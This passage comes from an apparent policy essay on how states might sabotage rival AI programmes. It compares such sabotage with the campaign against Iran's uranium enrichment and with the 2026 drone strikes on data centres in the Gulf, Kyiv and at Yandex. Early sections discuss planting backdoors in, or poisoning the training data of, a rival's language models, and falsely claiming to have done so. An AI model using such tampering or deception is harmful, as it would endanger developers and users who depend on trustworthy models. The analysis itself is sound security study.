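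Covert sabotage is attractive because it need not kill anyone, the attacker can deny responsibility, and the rival may blame its own engineers, as Iran reportedly did when the Stuxnet malware damaged its enrichment machines. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ranks sabotage options by severity, from cyberattacks on training runs and data centres up to nuclear detonations. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* calls poisoning a rival's training data "a low-cost method of sabotage" and cites the finding about a near-constant number of documents. But that finding concerns backdoors, and a backdoor would not by itself slow the rival down.

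An attacker that wants to slow a rival without being noticed has to keep the damage small. If a hidden fault wasted 5% of the computing power of a rival whose compute triples every year, the rival would make up the loss in about 17 days. A fault that wasted half would set the rival back more than seven months, but its engineers would almost certainly start looking for the cause. They might take weeks to find it, so the attacker would still gain something.

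Stopping a whole country's AI development this way would be much harder, because the fault would have to stay hidden at many developers. If twenty developers each looked for faults independently, and the fault had a 90% chance of escaping notice for a year at each one, the chance that all of them would miss it would be about 12% (0.9 to the power of 20). The chance would be higher if they all relied on the same checks. Where developers use different software, the attacker would need a separate fault for each, and every extra operation would increase the risk of getting caught.

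A hidden fault in shared software also becomes useless to an attacker everywhere soon after one person finds it. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a Linux machine were taking about half a second longer. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression tool included in many Linux systems. Someone had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the volunteer who maintained it. Freund published his findings, and Linux distributors withdrew the affected versions within days, before they had reached most servers.

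Freund was partly lucky, and nobody knows how many similar backdoors remain undiscovered. An attacker might damage one important training run at a carefully chosen moment. But keeping a whole country's developers behind for years would take repeated successes against engineers who, after the first discovery, would know what to look for.

### Making a state distrust its own models

Delaney points out that China might be able to plant a backdoor in American models, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then not trust its own models with sensitive work. That would make it harder to turn a lead in AI into a military advantage, even if the models were as capable as before.

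Such a claim could be hard to disprove, because ordinary tests miss backdoors. China's unproven suspicions about Nvidia's H20 chips may already have helped turn Chinese buyers away from them. A general deciding whether to let an AI system choose targets would have even more reason to be careful than a chip buyer.

But distrust would not stop AI development. Companies could keep training and selling models for everyday work, where an occasional failure is tolerable. For sensitive uses, a government could have a model trained on more carefully chosen data. It could also check what the model does, without needing to know what is hidden in its weights. Hu and colleagues recommend limiting an AI system's access to other systems, screening its commands before they run and asking a person to confirm the risky ones. These precautions would slow the military's use of AI, but many would be sensible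 even if no one had tampered with the model.

A state that falsely claims to have sabotaged a rival's AI development risks retaliation. The rival would also inspect its data and software more closely, which would make real sabotage harder later.

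## Iran's enrichment programme: two decades of sabotage and bombing

No state is publicly known to have run a long campaign to sabotage another country's AI development. The best-documented campaign against a technology programme is the one against Iran's uranium enrichment, which has included malware, killings, explosions and bombing. For most of the campaign, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, counted Iran's centrifuges and weighed its uranium. Outsiders can therefore check much of what the earlier attacks achieved, though they know far less about the recent ones.

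Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the type of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, most nuclear power stations need 3% to 5%, and nuclear weapons usually need about 90%. Iran enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges, which it links in groups called cascades. By the standard formula, enriching uranium to 5% takes about two thirds of the work needed to reach 90%, and enriching it to 60% takes more than 95% of that work. A stock of partly enriched uranium therefore leaves less work to do to make a bomb, even if someone destroys the centrifuges that produced it.

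### Stuxnet, 2009 to 2010

Stuxnet was malware that broke centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) names the United States and Israel as its main developers, though neither government has officially acknowledged its role. President George W. Bush reportedly wanted an alternative to supporting an Israeli airstrike or relying on diplomacy alone.

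In May 2009 Iran was feeding uranium into 4,920 centrifuges, according to Fox News (2014). The table gives the IAEA's later counts at Natanz.

| Date | Centrifuges installed | In cascades being fed with uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2009 | 8,692 | About 3,940 |
| 29 January 2010 | 8,610 | 3,772 |
| 5 November 2010 | 8,426 | 4,816 |

The 2010 counts come from the IAEA's February 2010 report and its November report, IAEA (2010). The 2009 row comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, by Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), who concluded from the agency's reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. In the worst-affected section of the plant, operators had disconnected 11 of 18 cascades by the end of January 2010, and six cascades were still idle in August.

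Iran's centrifuges often broke without sabotage. Officials close to the IAEA put normal failures at up to 10% a year, or roughly 220 in three months for a plant of that size. A loss of 1,000 was more than four times that. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not rule out a batch of badly made machines.

The loss was about 11% of the centrifuges installed. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts it at a fifth, which fits if the loss is measured against the 4,920 machines enriching uranium in May 2009.

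Hundreds of replacement centrifuges soon arrived, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011). By early November 2010, the number of centrifuges in use had almost returned to its level 18 months earlier. Later that month, Iran stopped enrichment at Natanz for up to a week. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) speculated that Stuxnet was the cause, but Iran gave no reason.

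Iran later built up its own cyber forces and attacked American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco, where malware disabled tens of thousands of computers in 2012. Stuxnet had also spread beyond Natanz, infecting more than 100,000 computers around the world.

### Did Stuxnet set Iran back?

Stuxnet was initially estimated to have delayed Iran's nuclear programme by three to five years, but later estimates put the delay at months.

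The sabotage arguably caused a real setback, because Iran would otherwise have expanded enrichment faster. Albright's organisation, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), calculated that Iran needed 5,860 centrifuges to produce as much enriched uranium as about 4,820 would have produced a year earlier. Materials for new machines were also limited. In early 2011 the institute estimated that Iran could build only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in total, Iran Times reported. With about 9,000 in place and 1,000 lost to ordinary breakage, the 1,000 lost to sabotage would have been a fifth to a half of what remained. But the estimate was too low, since Iran had installed more than 18,000 centrifuges of this type by 2014.

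Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that Stuxnet had achieved little. She called the evidence of its impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and suggested that the malware might even have helped Iran on balance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, the plant's performance had risen year on year and Iran had learned to protect it better. After the attack, Iran produced 120 kg of low-enriched uranium a month, up from 80 kg, according to IAEA figures.

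The attack could have done damage even though Iran's output rose. In November 2009, Iran was using fewer than half of its installed centrifuges. It could replace broken machines in the cascades that were enriching uranium and leave others idle, so the damage would have slowed its expansion without cutting its output.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), concluded that the attack had at best slowed enrichment temporarily. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, an exchange with Lucas Kello of Oxford University, he explained that the attackers had to limit the damage because they depended on secrecy. Once researchers had discovered Stuxnet, security experts around the world gave Iran free advice and software fixes.

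Kello replied that the destruction of hundreds of centrifuges was part of a series of increasingly harmful cyberattacks. He argued that states might have refrained from worse attacks because they feared retaliation, not because the weapons were weak. That is a fair point about the potential of future attacks, but Lindsay and Barzashka give a better account of this attack's effects.

### The killings of scientists

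Attackers killed four Iranian scientists linked to the nuclear programme between January 2010 and January 2012. Iran blamed Israel, which did not claim responsibility. Another scientist, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bombing in November 2010 and became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation about three months later.

The effect on the programme is hard to measure, because the dead men's colleagues continued the work and nobody outside the programme knows what they would have achieved had the men lived. Enrichment continued, and Iran's total production of low-enriched uranium rose from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg by 2013, according to figures cited by the Cato Institute.

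In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western officials regarded as the former leader of Iran's nuclear weapons work. Within days, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20% and an end to extra inspections unless other countries eased sanctions. Iran reached 20% in January 2021. The next month it told the agency it would stop its voluntary transparency measures, according to IAEA (2021). These included the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to places a country has not declared as nuclear sites.

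Israel killed at least 14 more scientists in June 2025, by its own officials' count. Abbasi was among them.

### The explosions at Natanz in 2020 and 2021

A fire and explosion in July 2020 destroyed about three quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, according to The Intercept (2021). In September 2020, Iran said it would build a replacement inside the nearby mountains.

In April 2021 another explosion cut off the electricity at Natanz. Iranian officials first denied that it had harmed the plant, then acknowledged that it had damaged centrifuges but played down the extent. The New York Times cited intelligence officials who expected Iran to need at least nine months to restore production.

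Within a week of the explosion, Iran had begun enriching uranium to 60% for the first time. It also brought in more advanced centrifuges, and its stock of uranium at 20% reached 63 kg, according to Energy Bulletin. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that only countries making nuclear weapons enriched uranium to 60%. Iran may have lost months of production at Natanz because of the attack, but by the end of the month it was closer to weapons-grade uranium than before.

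Two months later, an attack on a workshop that made centrifuge parts also damaged the IAEA's cameras there. Iran did not let the agency replace them for about six months, and it later moved the work to an underground site at Natanz.

### The strikes of June 2025

The bombing in June 2025 did far more damage. Israel attacked from 13 to 24 June, and the United States hit three nuclear sites on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants known to inspectors, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. President Donald Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme.

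Before the strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which Grossi said would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors have not been able to check the uranium since the strikes.

The IAEA was carrying out near-daily inspections before the war. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian news site's version of the agency's latest report, describes what followed. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff at the end of June. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared that agreement over on 20 November.

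In between, inspectors visited some undamaged sites, including the Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Meanwhile, European governments had triggered the return of UN sanctions, partly because Iran had not resumed full cooperation. Iran then stopped carrying out the Cairo agreement.

### The war of 2026 and the missing uranium

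On 28 February 2026, eight months after the strikes that Trump said had obliterated the programme, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Trump has said the aim was to stop Iran building a nuclear weapon. The attackers hit nuclear sites, and Iran's retaliation included strikes on data centres in the Gulf. The most intense fighting wound down in April, but talks on limiting Iran's nuclear work never got going, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

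In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. That month inspectors visited Bushehr, but they have had no access to other key sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 covers the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% and another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. The agency cannot verify where any of it is or confirm that Iran has not diverted it. As Tabnak points out, this does not prove diversion. Grossi said in June that most people believed the highly enriched uranium was still near Isfahan.

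The agency is also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it has never seen. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the bombing began the next day, when inspectors were due to visit. Diplomats suspect that the plant is in a network of tunnels (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*), but the IAEA does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

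The bombing hit the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, but it is uncertain how long its effects will last. There is little public evidence of what Iran is doing now. Iran says inspections cannot resume while Trump threatens further attacks, and the United States is offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work that inspectors used to collect routinely.

### Sabotage compared with the 2015 agreement

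Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The table shows how its stock of enriched uranium changed before and after the agreement.

| Date | Enriched uranium | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2008 | 839 kg produced so far | Under 5% |
| October 2010 | 3,135 kg of low-enriched uranium produced so far | 20% |
| Early 2014 | 7,609 kg in stock at up to 5%, plus a small amount at 20% | 20% |
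| January 2016 to June 2019 | At most 300 kg | 3.67% |
| June 2025 | 440.9 kg at 60%, plus 8,599.6 kg at lower levels | 60% |
| November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

Amounts up to 2019 are for uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into the centrifuges. Uranium makes up about two thirds of its weight. The 2025 amounts are for the uranium alone. The figure for early 2014 comes from IAEA (2014).

Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew during the Stuxnet attack and the first killings of its nuclear scientists, then fell by about 98% under the 2015 nuclear agreement. In December 2015 Iran shipped more than 11,000 kg to Russia. It also took about two thirds of its centrifuges out of service and accepted closer inspection. American officials estimated that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months.

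Unlike sabotage, the agreement required concessions to Iran, which got access to frozen money and could sell its oil more freely. Some of the limits were also due to expire after 10 or 15 years. Like repeated sabotage, a negotiated limit works only while the parties maintain it. Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, and in July 2019 Iran exceeded the limit on its stock.

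Supporters of sabotage can argue that it made the agreement possible. Stuxnet may have helped delay an Israeli airstrike while diplomats talked, and several kinds of pressure may have made Iran more willing to compromise. The Cato Institute disputes the second claim, noting that Iran had offered concessions as early as 2003, when it had only 164 centrifuges running. It sees no sign that the damaged machines led to Iran's later offers. Sanctions probably put more pressure on Iran than losing 1,000 centrifuges, which it replaced within a year.

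The 2025 bombing reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium more than the agreement had. But since the bombing, inspectors have not been able to find the stock of enriched uranium, which they could measure under the agreement.

### How an AI programme might respond in the same way

Iran's experience is a closer guide to how a country might rebuild after sabotage than nuclear deterrence, which supporters of MAIM draw on. A government whose data centres came under attack could repair them, as Iran repaired Natanz. It could use surviving equipment for its most important work, as Iran seems to have done after Stuxnet. It would also have a reason to spread its computers over more sites and put some underground.

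Attacks would probably make an AI programme harder to monitor as well. AI companies now announce new data centres, describe their chips in technical papers and disclose their suppliers to investors. A government at war would stop much of this. No international agency inspects AI development, so there would be no inspectors to expel, but the attacker would still know less when planning a second strike than it did before the first, and would find it harder to tell how long the damage had lasted.

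Iran's programme became more dangerous after some of the attacks, partly because its government wanted to show that pressure would not work. A government whose AI development was attacked could likewise give its developers more money, put them under military control or drop safety rules that slowed them down.

### Why AI would be harder to stop than enrichment

Iran's government owned the whole enrichment programme and ran it at a few large sites, whereas the United States and China each have many AI developers. An AI developer that loses chips can also rent replacements abroad, which Iran could not do with centrifuges.

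The stock of AI chips is growing much faster than Iran's stock of centrifuges did. Iran lost 11% of its centrifuges to Stuxnet. If an attack destroyed the same share of a country's AI chips, a country whose compute tripled every year would make up the loss in about six weeks. Much of the new equipment would serve paying customers, so companies would want to replace lost chips even without government support.

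Enriched uranium is a physical material that has to be stored somewhere, whereas an AI developer can keep copies of its model weights in many places. Outsiders can also measure uranium, so a treaty can limit a country to 300 kg enriched to 3.67%, but no equally clear line separates an acceptable AI model from a dangerous one. This makes a negotiated limit on AI harder too, though governments could count chips and large data centres.

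### Why AI could be easier to stop than enrichment

Iran made its own centrifuges, even under sanctions, but no country makes advanced AI chips without foreign equipment. A country that lost most of its chips might therefore wait years for replacements, particularly if the suppliers' governments supported the attacker. The six-week estimate assumes that deliveries continue.

Centrifuges are also easier to hide than data centres. A plant that makes enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year needs well under a megawatt of electricity, so it can run in a tunnel with a modest power supply. The smallest data centres that Anthropic will now consider need 50 megawatts, and the largest AI sites need far more. A government could put some of the equipment underground, but it would struggle to hide the power lines and the heat.

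Finally, Iran's uranium will still be useful in a hundred years, whereas an AI developer's chips and models fall behind the best ones within a few years. A developer that could no longer get new chips would gradually lose its position even if it kept all the chips and models it had. Delay is therefore more valuable against an AI programme than it was against Iran, provided the attacker's own programme keeps advancing.

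## Attacks on data centres in 2026: the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine

In 2026 armed forces began attacking large commercial data centres. Iran hit three of Amazon's in the Gulf in March, Russia hit several in Kyiv in September, and Ukraine hit five in Russia in October, including three owned by Yandex, Russia's leading AI company. These strikes are the best available evidence of how a computing service recovers from a military attack. But no attacker was trying to stop a frontier AI developer, and most of the services that failed were ordinary cloud services such as websites, payments and file storage.

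### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

In the early days of Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and damaged another in Bahrain, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. AWS told customers that the strikes had damaged the buildings, disrupted their power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage.

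Customers lost access to the servers they rented and the data they stored at these sites. AWS groups its data centres into regions around the world, so a customer with a recent copy of its data in, say, Europe could rent servers there, load the copy and redirect its users. A customer without such a copy first had to recover its data from whatever equipment still worked. Many companies keep everything in one region, because a second copy costs money or because the law requires them to store data in the country.

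In September, about six months after the strikes, AWS concluded that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at two of the damaged sites. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data that had remained accessible, but the size of the loss is unclear. AWS has promised to replace the damaged equipment.

### Russian strikes on Kyiv

Russia had hit Ukrainian telecommunications many times since 2022 but began attacking them systematically in September 2026, according to Anatolii Frolenkov of the internet exchange 1-IX, quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's latest target*. A drone attack on 23 September disrupted internet access for around 100,000 households in and near Kyiv. Over the next three days, Russia hit data centres that served internet providers, web hosts and television channels.

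Some companies recovered quickly. The internet provider Utels reconnected most of its customers within about two hours, according to *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* (Antoniuk, 2026). Datagroup kept all its services running from backup sites after a strike damaged its data centre (Meduza, *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’*, 2026). But Russia hit Cosmonova's data centre on two consecutive days and forced it to shut down, which interrupted several television channels.

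The web host MiroHost lost the data centre that housed its equipment in Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent reported its founder as saying 90% to 95% of its customers used servers abroad and noticed nothing.

Oksana Ferchuk, Ukraine's digital minister, said that many data centres in Kyiv had stopped working but that government services had continued, according to UA.News' *Data centers in Kyiv have been damaged*. The government keeps copies of its data in foreign clouds and in underground data centres. Datagroup and MiroHost had similar experiences, which supports her account, although a wartime minister has good reason to sound reassuring. Ukraine had prepared for years. Days before the invasion in February 2022, its parliament changed the law to let ministries store data in public clouds.

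### Ukrainian strikes on Yandex

Yandex runs Russia's largest search engine, a taxi and delivery business, a cloud service and the YandexGPT language models. On 8 October 2026 Ukrainian drones started a fire at its data centre in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, and the company closed the site. A strike the next day disabled several modules of its data centre in Kaluga, and a strike on 11 October closed the one in Vladimir. In four days Yandex lost the use of all or part of three of its five large data centres.

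The three sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, out of roughly 1.8 gigawatts in all of Russia, according to URBC's *«Могут быть проблемы на сервере»* (2026). Since the Kaluga site was only partly out of action, the strikes disabled between 3% and 6% of the country's data-centre capacity. Anthropic was due to have about 30 times the three sites' combined capacity by the end of 2026.

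The disruption was much wider than 6%. The strike on Vladimir alone affected more than 80 services, including the interface through which other companies use YandexGPT, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. Search, maps, email, payments and smart speakers had problems, as did supermarkets, property websites and accounting software that ran on Yandex's cloud. People reported that they couldn't order Yandex taxis in Serbia, Kazakhstan, Belarus and Armenia, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Third Yandex data center in Russia shut down following reported drone attack*.

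Yandex took weeks to recover. The dates below come from the company's statements to the Russian press, mainly in Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) and Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 8 to 11 October | Strikes close two data centres and part of a third |
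| 23 October | Key cloud services are working again |
| 29 October | Key functions of all services are working again, though not every feature |
| 10 November | Cloud customers have access to 97.16% of their data; Yandex says the rest is lost |
| 18 November | Yandex Cloud's emergency period ends |
| 30 November | Users can reach 99.99% of the data on Yandex Disk, its file-storage service |

The Russian state outlet Ukraina.ru, in *"Яндекс" держит удар* (2026), announced as early as 14 October that Yandex had successfully moved its key systems to reserve sites. This overstated Yandex's success. Yandex had kept services running only by sharply limiting their features, as Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026) reports. Taxi drivers improvised by taking orders by phone and receiving addresses by text message.

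Yandex's engineers got services working again long before anyone could have repaired the damaged data centres. They restored payments and transfers first, then credit products and transaction histories, and opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months. Mediasat reports that rebuilding the data centres could take up to six months, assuming no further attacks.

Whether customers lost data permanently depended largely on backups. Yandex said it could not recover the last 2.84% of cloud data because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform (Meduza, *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data*, 2026). Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. Yandex Disk stored copies of each file at different sites, and by the end of November Yandex had not confirmed any case in which every copy was lost.

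### Did the strikes damage Russian AI?

Yandex trains its models on three supercomputers. Two were at Sasovo and one was at Vladimir, both sites that the drones shut down. The three machines contain about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips, according to figures Yandex published when it built them in 2021. An A100 does roughly a third of the work of an H100, so they match about 1,200 H100s, a tiny amount by American or Chinese standards.

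Russia would find even that hard to replace. German Gref, the head of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and Yandex's main rival in AI, said in September that the difficulty of buying modern chips was the biggest reason for Russia's lag. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* reports that importers have to go through intermediaries and pay extra. The Council on Foreign Relations article, published five days after the last Yandex strike, predicted that the attacks would set Russian AI back because Yandex would struggle to replace these chips.

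Later in October, however, Yandex said the supercomputers were undamaged and had been moved to new sites, Kommersant reported. Nobody has independently confirmed this, and Yandex would have reason not to disclose such a loss. If the claim is true, the company lost some months of training but no irreplaceable chips. Yandex gave no date for restarting the machines, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА* (2026).

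The strikes may also have slowed training in another way. Yandex's servers handle far fewer requests at night, and the company had built a system that uses the idle ones to train models until morning. The strikes left fewer servers to handle requests, so presumably fewer were idle at night.

On 14 October drones hit a Sberbank data centre under construction in Balakovo, on the Volga. It is due to open in 2027 with Russia's largest supercomputer, and Mediasat puts the project's cost at 30 billion roubles, about $360 million. Sberbank said its services were running normally, which is plausible if the site was not yet in use. But users reported trouble with the bank's online services and its GigaChat model, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones reportedly hit Sberbank data center in Russia*. Any real damage would delay the opening, and by early December there was no public sign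 of a delay.

According to a Reuters article published by CNA, the strikes appeared to target Russia's ambition to match American and Chinese AI. President Volodymyr Zelensky described them as an answer to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. He may have had both aims. Even complete success would have had little effect on the leading AI developers, none of which is Russian. Sberbank says Russian models are six to nine months behind American and Chinese ones, while a Russian university cited by the Council on Foreign Relations puts the lag at up to three to five years. These estimates are so far apart that outsiders could not detect a delay of a few months.

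### Moving work abroad and moving it within one country

An AWS customer in Dubai could restart its business in Ireland, but Yandex had to find space inside Russia, in its own surviving data centres and other companies', with help from the Russian digital ministry. Russian law requires companies to keep Russians' personal data in the country, and few foreign providers would have taken Yandex's work anyway. Yandex is not under Western sanctions, as Cyprus Mail's *Drones hit Yandex site in first major attack on Russian data hub* (2026) notes, but restrictions on exports to Russia still affect what it can buy.

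Being confined to Russia made Yandex's recovery slower and more awkward, but Yandex still recovered, partly because the strikes left at least 94% of the country's data-centre capacity untouched. If the strikes had stopped half the country's capacity, other operators would have had little to spare, and Yandex would have competed for it with banks, ministries and mobile networks. Yandex's three-week recovery is therefore a poor guide to how long recovery from a much larger attack would take.

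Some AWS customers permanently lost data because they had kept it only at the damaged sites, even though AWS has data centres on several continents. MiroHost is far smaller, but most of its customers were already hosted abroad when the strike came.

An AI developer whose domestic data centres were attacked would also look for chips elsewhere. For a Chinese developer, that could mean renting them in Southeast Asia, which the American rule of November 2026 makes harder. The rule is meant to slow China's AI in peacetime, but it also removes some of the computing capacity China could fall back on in a war. A training run is harder to move than a website because the new site needs thousands of suitable chips with fast connections between them.

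### Dispersal, backups and air defence

Before the Yandex strikes, the Kremlin told data-centre operators to prepare for drone attacks, according to Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026). Russian companies and officials took several further steps after the strikes.

Yandex is spreading its cloud over more sites in different regions. It has also switched on backups by default for new virtual machines, the slices of a server that customers rent, according to Prime's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ более чем к 97% данных в Yandex Cloud* (2026). Customers can still opt out. Default backups are probably the cheapest effective defence against permanent loss, provided that at least one copy is stored where the next strike will not reach it.

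Spreading the servers themselves costs more. Frolenkov says duplicate equipment and backup routes limit the damage from any one strike, but many Ukrainian providers cannot afford enough of them. A former head of Yandex Ukraine estimates that around 80% of Russia's data centres are in Moscow and the surrounding region, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*. Russian businesses have discussed building data centres in countries friendly to Moscow.

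On 2 November President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that requires commercial data centres to reserve 10% of their capacity for a list of services that the government wants to keep available during attacks and internet shutdowns. Operators cannot sell this capacity to ordinary customers. Ten per cent of Russia's total capacity of 1.8 gigawatts would be about 180 megawatts, more than the three Yandex sites had together. The actual reserve will be smaller, because the total includes state and corporate data centres that the decree does not cover.

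Ukrainian MP Oleksandr Fediienko says it is impossible to put air defences at every data centre, according to InternetUA's *«Неможливо поставити ППО на кожен дата-центр»* (2026). He argues that only the state can provide them, since companies cannot defend themselves against air attack. Russia's defence ministry claimed to have shot down 479 drones over 16 regions and Crimea on the night of the Vladimir strike, The Free Press Journal reported. Even if the figure is right, enough drones got through to close the data centre and cut power to parts of the city.

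In late October, Russia's digital ministry issued guidelines that sort data centres into three tiers. The top tier covers sites whose loss could disrupt key state functions for an hour or more. The ministry recommends camouflage, reinforced structures and electronic warfare systems, and underground construction for the most important sites. Representatives of the Russian IT industry expect protection to raise providers' prices by about 10%, according to UA.News' *Russia plans to move its data centers underground due to Ukrainian attacks*. This forecast covers the whole industry, and nobody seems to have published the cost of burying a large AI site.

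### Can a country bury its AI data centres?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, argues that burying data centres is impractical. This matters to the proposal because a state can deter a rival only by threatening data centres it can damage.

Governments at war in 2026 are already moving data infrastructure below ground or considering it. Ukraine keeps some state data underground and is moving more infrastructure there. The governor of Kemerovo, a Russian coal-mining region, has suggested putting data centres in disused open-pit mines and quarries. Burying a data centre looks less extravagant than it did in 2025 if the alternative is losing it to a drone worth a tiny fraction of its cost.

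But these projects mostly protect government records and essential services, which need modest amounts of computing. A large AI site uses hundreds of megawatts, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat that the owner must bring back to the surface. Excavation also takes time. If a developer waited three extra years for a buried site while its rival's compute tripled every year, the rival would end the wait with 27 times as much compute as it had at the start. Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right about the largest training sites, at least for a country in a hurry.

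A country could bury only a smaller cluster for its most important research, along with copies of its model weights, and leave the chips that serve ordinary customers above ground. An underground site would still depend on power lines and cooling equipment at the surface, so an attacker could interrupt its work. But the chips would survive, and the owner could restart them after repairing the power and cooling. A country that cannot buy new chips might then lose weeks instead of years.

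Underground sites can also worsen relations between states. A state that still wanted to stop the work might choose a more violent attack, using heavier weapons that can reach targets small drones cannot. A government that saw its rival digging might also suspect that the rival was preparing to ignore its threats.

### Retaliation, insurance and Stargate UAE

Ukraine hit its first major Russian data centre, a Yandex site, about two weeks after the most intense Russian strikes on Kyiv. "We always respond in kind," Zelensky told journalists on the day of the Yandex strike, according to The Kyiv Independent. Within ten days Ukraine had also targeted Sberbank and VK, a social media company, which said its services had stayed available.

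Each side offered a justification. Russia's defence ministry said two of the Kyiv data centres served the Ukrainian military and security agencies. Nobody could verify that, and Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called them civilian infrastructure that people need for air-raid warnings. Most large data centres have thousands of customers, so an attacker can nearly always find a customer with some connection to the military. An attacker could make the same argument about AI data centres, particularly if the developer sold its models to a defence ministry.

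Neither Russia nor Ukraine stopped its attacks after the other retaliated. But they were already fighting a full-scale war, and data centres were a small addition to a list of targets that included refineries, ports and warehouses. The same is true of Iran's strikes on Amazon. These cases don't show how a government at peace would respond if a rival bombed its data centres to slow its AI development. That government would have much less reason to treat the attack as routine.

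Much of the financial loss fell on customers and investors. On 10 October Yandex added drone and missile attacks to the events that can excuse it from its contractual obligations, but gave its cloud customers free service for the rest of the month. It later withdrew its financial forecast for 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026). Insuring data centres in the Gulf now costs more. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which all have data centres there, cannot reasonably promise customers that the disruption won't happen again.

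Iran has used that uncertainty to make threats. In October its security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed. Iran has also explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI is developing with the Emirati company G42 and several American partners. The original plan was for a ten-square-mile site, but the project is reportedly under review after the Iranian attacks.

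If the partners shrink or postpone Stargate UAE, Iran will have delayed part of a frontier developer's expansion without hitting the campus. None of the actual strikes of 2026 is known to have caused such a delay. OpenAI and its partners could still install the chips in another country with enough electricity.

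## Training across many sites, and copies of the result

The companies that recovered fastest from the strikes of 2026 were already running their services in more than one place. AI developers have usually kept each large training run at a single site, where one strike could stop it. Newer methods let them split a run among distant sites, and copies of a model can survive even if every machine that trained it is destroyed.

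### Why training has usually needed one place

A developer typically splits a training run among many chips by giving each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different part of the data. At every step, each group calculates gradients, numbers that show how to adjust the model's parameters to reduce its errors. The groups average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, which keeps the copies identical. No group can start the next step until the averages arrive.

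Fast cables inside one building keep the wait for each exchange short, but over a slower link the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting. Suppose two sites are training a model with 10 billion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit number. Each exchange is then 160 gigabits, which takes 160 seconds to send at 1 gigabit per second. If the calculations for a step take 5 seconds, the chips are idle for 160 of every 165 seconds, or about 97% of the time.

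Training over home internet connections would be far slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 this way, with uploads at 60 megabits per second, would take about 5,000 years.

### Low-communication training

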